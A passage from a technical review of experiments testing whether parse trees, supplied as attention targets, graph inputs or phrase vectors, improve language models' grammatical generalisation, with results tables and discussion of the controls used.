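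Tree models also did better at summarising news articles. The model with non-binary trees and no phrase vectors scored 20.9 for average overlap with human summaries, against 18.8 for the word-only model. However, the tree models received a parser's trees for the article as part of the input, and Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the fixed-tree control on this task. The tree model took 51 milliseconds to generate each word piece, compared with 5.6 for the word-only model.

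### Shaping attention without adding tokens

A model can learn from trees during training without producing any brackets. In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024) used an auxiliary loss to train one attention head to follow the parse. Strubell and colleagues had also trained a single head on parses, but their encoder had access to the whole sentence. A left-to-right model computes its attention before the next word is available, so Yoshida and colleagues based the target on that next word's place in the tree.

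They count the links between two words in the tree and call this number D. When the model is about to predict word i + 1, the target weight for an earlier word j is

S(j) = exp(−D(i + 1, j)) / Σ_k exp(−D(i + 1, k))

Suppose the model has read "John ate the" and the next word is "apple". In the dependency parse, "apple" is one link from "ate", one from "the" and two from "John". The target weights are therefore 42 percent for "ate", 42 percent for "the" and 16 percent for "John". The training loss adds a penalty for departing from these targets:

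L = L_words + λ D_KL(S ‖ W)

Here W is the head's actual attention, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and grows as they move apart. The model averages this term over the words of a sentence. After training, the model needs no parser and runs at the speed of an ordinary language model.

Yoshida and colleagues trained models with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 on about 1.8 million sentences, with λ = 0.5 and the extra loss on one head in the last layer. Their controls kept the extra loss but replaced the real distances. One control used random distances drawn from the same distribution, and another used the number of words between two positions. Each score is the average of two runs, followed by the standard deviation.

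| Distances in the attention loss | Generalisation |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary language model) | 71.7 ± 0.3 |
| Random | 69.0 ± 1.0 |
| Number of words apart | 70.1 ± 3.5 |
| Dependency tree | 77.1 ± 0.2 |
| Phrase-structure tree | 75.8 ± 0.0 |
| Binary phrase-structure tree | 73.0 ± 1.8 |

The improvement with dependency trees therefore did not come from constraining attention in general or from encouraging attention to nearby words. This addresses a doubt about the penalty experiment by Chen and colleagues, which did not separate syntactic attention from local attention. But Yoshida and colleagues tested only a reward, so their controls cannot explain why Chen's penalty did damage.

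Unlike Zhao's tree models, the model trained on dependency trees predicted words about as well as the ordinary one, with a perplexity of 47.7 against 47.5. Perplexity rose steadily with λ, and generalisation was best at λ = 0.5. Supervising more heads did not help further.

Training on dependency trees beat training on phrase-structure trees by the widest margin on agreement. In "The author next to the senators is good", the earlier word closest to "is" in the dependency tree is its subject, "author". In the phrase-structure tree, "the" and "to" are just as close. The dependency model did worse than the ordinary one only on sentences that briefly mislead readers. On those, a model does well if it assigns low probability to the word that would surprise a reader.

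TreeReg, a method by Nandi, Manning and Murty, turns the brackets of a parse into an auxiliary loss on the network's hidden states rather than on its attention weights. It adds no tokens.

### Do pretrained models still benefit?

All the models above were trained on little text by current standards. Yoshida and colleagues cite scores of 78.4 for GPT-2 and 79.7 for the much larger Chinchilla, slightly above the tree-planted model's 77.1. GPT-2 and Chinchilla were trained without trees, but on at least 250 times as much text. If more text has the same effect as trees, trees may add little to a model that has already finished pretraining.

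Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GiLT*, tested this with dependency graphs. A graph resembles a dependency tree, but a word can have more than one governing word, which helps to represent meaning. In "John wants to leave", for instance, "John" can depend on both verbs. As GiLT generates each word, it predicts the word's links to earlier words and adds them to the graph. It then adjusts its attention using the number of links each word has, its distance from the current word and its depth in the graph. The training loss is

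L = L_words + 0.2 L_links + 0.2 L_count

where L_links is the loss for predicting which words are linked, and L_count is the loss for predicting how many links each new word has.

Ordinary transformers trained from scratch scored 72.1 on generalisation with 252 million weights and 71.8 with 334 million. GiLT, with about 322 million, scored 79.7 with its best type of semantic graph, at nearly the same perplexity, so additional weights alone do not explain the gain. However, GiLT searched over many possible graphs during the test, and Huang and colleagues did not train a version on meaningless graphs.

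Ordinary dependency trees raised GiLT's score by only 0.2 points, but raised the tree-planted model's by 5.4. The benefit of a tree thus depends on how the network uses it, and also on the test. On a tenth of BLiMP's minimal pairs, the dependency-tree version of GiLT scored highest of the four, with 76.1 percent against 75.1 for the ordinary transformer.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the last 12 layers of a pretrained 355-million-weight GPT-2 with GiLT layers and trained the model further on newspaper text with graphs. As a control, they trained the original GPT-2 further on the same text without graphs.

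| Model | Generalisation | BLiMP sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Further training on text | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Further training on text and graphs | 85.5 | 83.2 |

Generalisation improved by 6.1 points, but 5.2 came from the text alone. The graphs added 0.9 points, compared with 7.6 when the model learned from scratch. Without the text-only control, the graphs would have seemed much more useful. The graphs also raised scores on four language-understanding tasks by about 0.3 to 1.2 points. These gains are small, like those Glavaš and Vulić found after training encoders to parse. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

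### Giving a large model the parse as input

Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, worked with much larger pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have roughly 7 and 8 billion weights. An external parser divides the input into phrases, and the method computes a vector for each phrase from the embeddings of its tokens. An added attention layer lets each token draw on these phrase vectors:

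h′ = h + 0.15 × m × Δh

Here h is the token's state and Δh is what the added layer takes from the phrases. A learned gate for each head scales that head's contribution to Δh, so the model can ignore a phrase that does not help. The mask m is 0 for tokens in the answer options of a multiple-choice question and 1 for other tokens, so the trees do not directly change the states of the option tokens.

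Gao and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions in three stages. They first adapted it to the question format with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen original weights. They then trained only the tree components, and finally trained both together. They trained the comparison model with LoRA for the same total number of steps, without trees. The acceptability score is a correlation with human judgements, multiplied by 100.

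| Model | Version | BLiMP | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 78.58 | 59.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA only | 80.87 | 53.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA and trees | 83.12 | 56.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 79.95 | 53.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA only | 80.70 | 53.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA and trees | 84.61 | 56.69 |

Training with trees raised BLiMP accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.9 points for Llama, compared with LoRA alone. On acceptability, Qwen trained with trees still did worse than the original model.

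The two trained versions differ in the number of weights trained as well as in the trees. LoRA alone trained about 10 million weights, while the tree version trained 1.55 billion for Qwen and 2.43 billion for Llama. Training more weights is not sufficient to produce the gain, because a version with the same tree components but a single training stage scored only 80.27 and 80.36 on BLiMP. A closer control would use the full three-stage procedure and the same number of weights, but with meaningless trees.

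Gao and colleagues tested damaged trees on Qwen. BLiMP accuracy was 78.25 percent with trees from a weaker parser, 74.36 percent with random trees and 60.55 percent with permuted ones. These results show that the model depends on its trees, but it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers retrained the model on the damaged trees. If they only swapped the trees at test time, the experiment resembles the one by Strubell and colleagues, in which a network that had learned to rely on good parses did worse with bad ones. The results would then be little evidence of how a model would develop if it were trained on meaningless trees from the start.

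Unlike GiLT and tree-planting, the method also needs the parser at test time. Its BLiMP score therefore measures the language model and the parser together. The score is good evidence that the model can use a parse, but much weaker evidence that training put more grammar into the model's own weights.

### Trees that the network invents

Some models build trees without being trained on example trees. The Tree Transformer, introduced in 2019, estimates in each layer how likely neighbouring words are to belong to the same phrase, and reduces attention between words in different phrases. Phrases can only grow from one layer to the next. The model is trained only to predict words, so any linguistic structure has to emerge because it helps with prediction.

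Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, found little sign that the model learns syntactic constituents. He pretrained a BERT-sized Tree Transformer on 51 million tokens. The probability it assigned to two neighbouring words sharing a phrase was close to 50 percent throughout the first layer, 75 percent in the second and 87.5 percent in the third. The model's formula gives these values when a word has no preference between its left and right neighbours. From the fourth layer upwards, the model was practically an ordinary transformer.

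The small differences between the probabilities were still enough to produce trees, and Ginn examined thousands of them. In simple sentences such as "the dogs run", the model grouped the determiner with the noun first in 93 percent of cases, as linguists would. But when an adjective came between them, it grouped the determiner with the adjective in 82 percent of cases, whereas most theories group the adjective with the noun. The model may simply have tended to join the first two words. It treated a relative clause as a single phrase only 5 percent of the time.

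Ginn also trained models to detect agreement errors. In one setting, the training and test sentences were of the same kind. In the other two, the models trained only on sentences where making the verb agree with the nearest noun on its left gave the same answer as making it agree with the subject, but were tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. One of these two test sets also had many nested clauses. The table gives average F1 over ten runs.

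| Model | Sentences like those in training | Rules disagree | Rules disagree, deep nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not pretrained | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree Transformer, not pretrained | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pretrained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree Transformer, pretrained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

The pretrained Tree Transformer did best on the deeply nested sentences, beating pretrained BERT by 2.8 points despite far less pretraining. But Ginn points out that imposing any structure, even a random one, can sometimes help a network learn. He also tested only one grammatical rule, in artificial English sentences.

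This negative result concerns a network that had to discover its own trees, so it does not contradict the gains from parser-supplied trees. It shows that a network with a place to represent phrases will not necessarily represent them there, though other designs may still succeed. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compared three designs that discover their own trees and found that one, the Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer, did better than ordinary transformers on minimal pairs. However, all three produced noticeably different trees when retrained on the same data. If a model's grammar score is stable while its trees change, the particular trees are unlikely to explain the score.

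### Would more ordinary data have done as well?

Fixed trees and random distances test whether the content of the extra labels matters, but not whether those labels help more than additional examples of the main task. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in chess, where a program can generate any number of examples of either kind.

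The main task was to predict the best move in a position. The auxiliary tasks were to predict the position after a move and to name a legal move. The table gives the share of best moves that Qwen3-14B predicted correctly when the board was shown as a text diagram.

| Best-move examples | Auxiliary examples | Correct moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 20.6 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 21.4 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 22.2 |
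| 100,000 | 200,000 | 22.6 |

With 300,000 examples in total, the mixture did about as well as best-move examples alone. The 0.4-point difference is 20 of the 5,000 test positions, too few to show that the auxiliary examples were better. They were useful as a substitute because they can be generated from the rules of chess alone, while best moves require analysis by a chess engine. Auxiliary tasks about the text of the diagram, such as reversing part of it, helped less than those about moves, so the content of the tasks mattered here too.

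For a language model, the equivalent of more best-move examples is more text. None of the experiments with trees quite compared adding trees with adding more text. Huang and colleagues controlled for the sentences that carried the graphs, but did not give the text-only model additional sentences in place of the graphs. This comparison would be especially informative because text is plentiful, whereas accurate trees require a parser trained on human annotation.

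### Missing structure or unused structure

If training on real trees improves a model's test performance, the ordinary model lacked something the test required. It may never have learned the relevant structure, or it may have learned the structure without reliably using it to predict words. Word probabilities alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the model will give "are" too high a probability after "The author next to the senators".

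The models trained from scratch had seen relatively little text, so they plausibly made many of their errors because they had not learned the relevant structure. GPT-2 and Chinchilla scored higher, which fits this explanation because it suggests that more text can provide much of what the trees provided. But more text could also help a model make better use of structure it has already learned.

It is more plausible that the pretrained GPT-2 already had grammatical knowledge it was not using. Training on a modest amount of newspaper text, without any trees, raised its generalisation score by 5.2 points, and that text is unlikely to have taught it much new grammar after its original pretraining. The model may instead have adapted to the test's style of isolated sentences, so that the grammar it already knew influenced its predictions more consistently.

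Gao and colleagues probed Qwen and Llama and found that parse trees became easier to recover from the lower and upper layers after training with trees. However, the added layers fed parser information into those same states, so the higher probe scores do not show what the original models lacked. A more direct test would be to probe an original model's states for the subject of the verb in the minimal pairs it gets wrong. If the probe found "author" even when the model gave "are" the higher probability, the structure was available but not used in the prediction.
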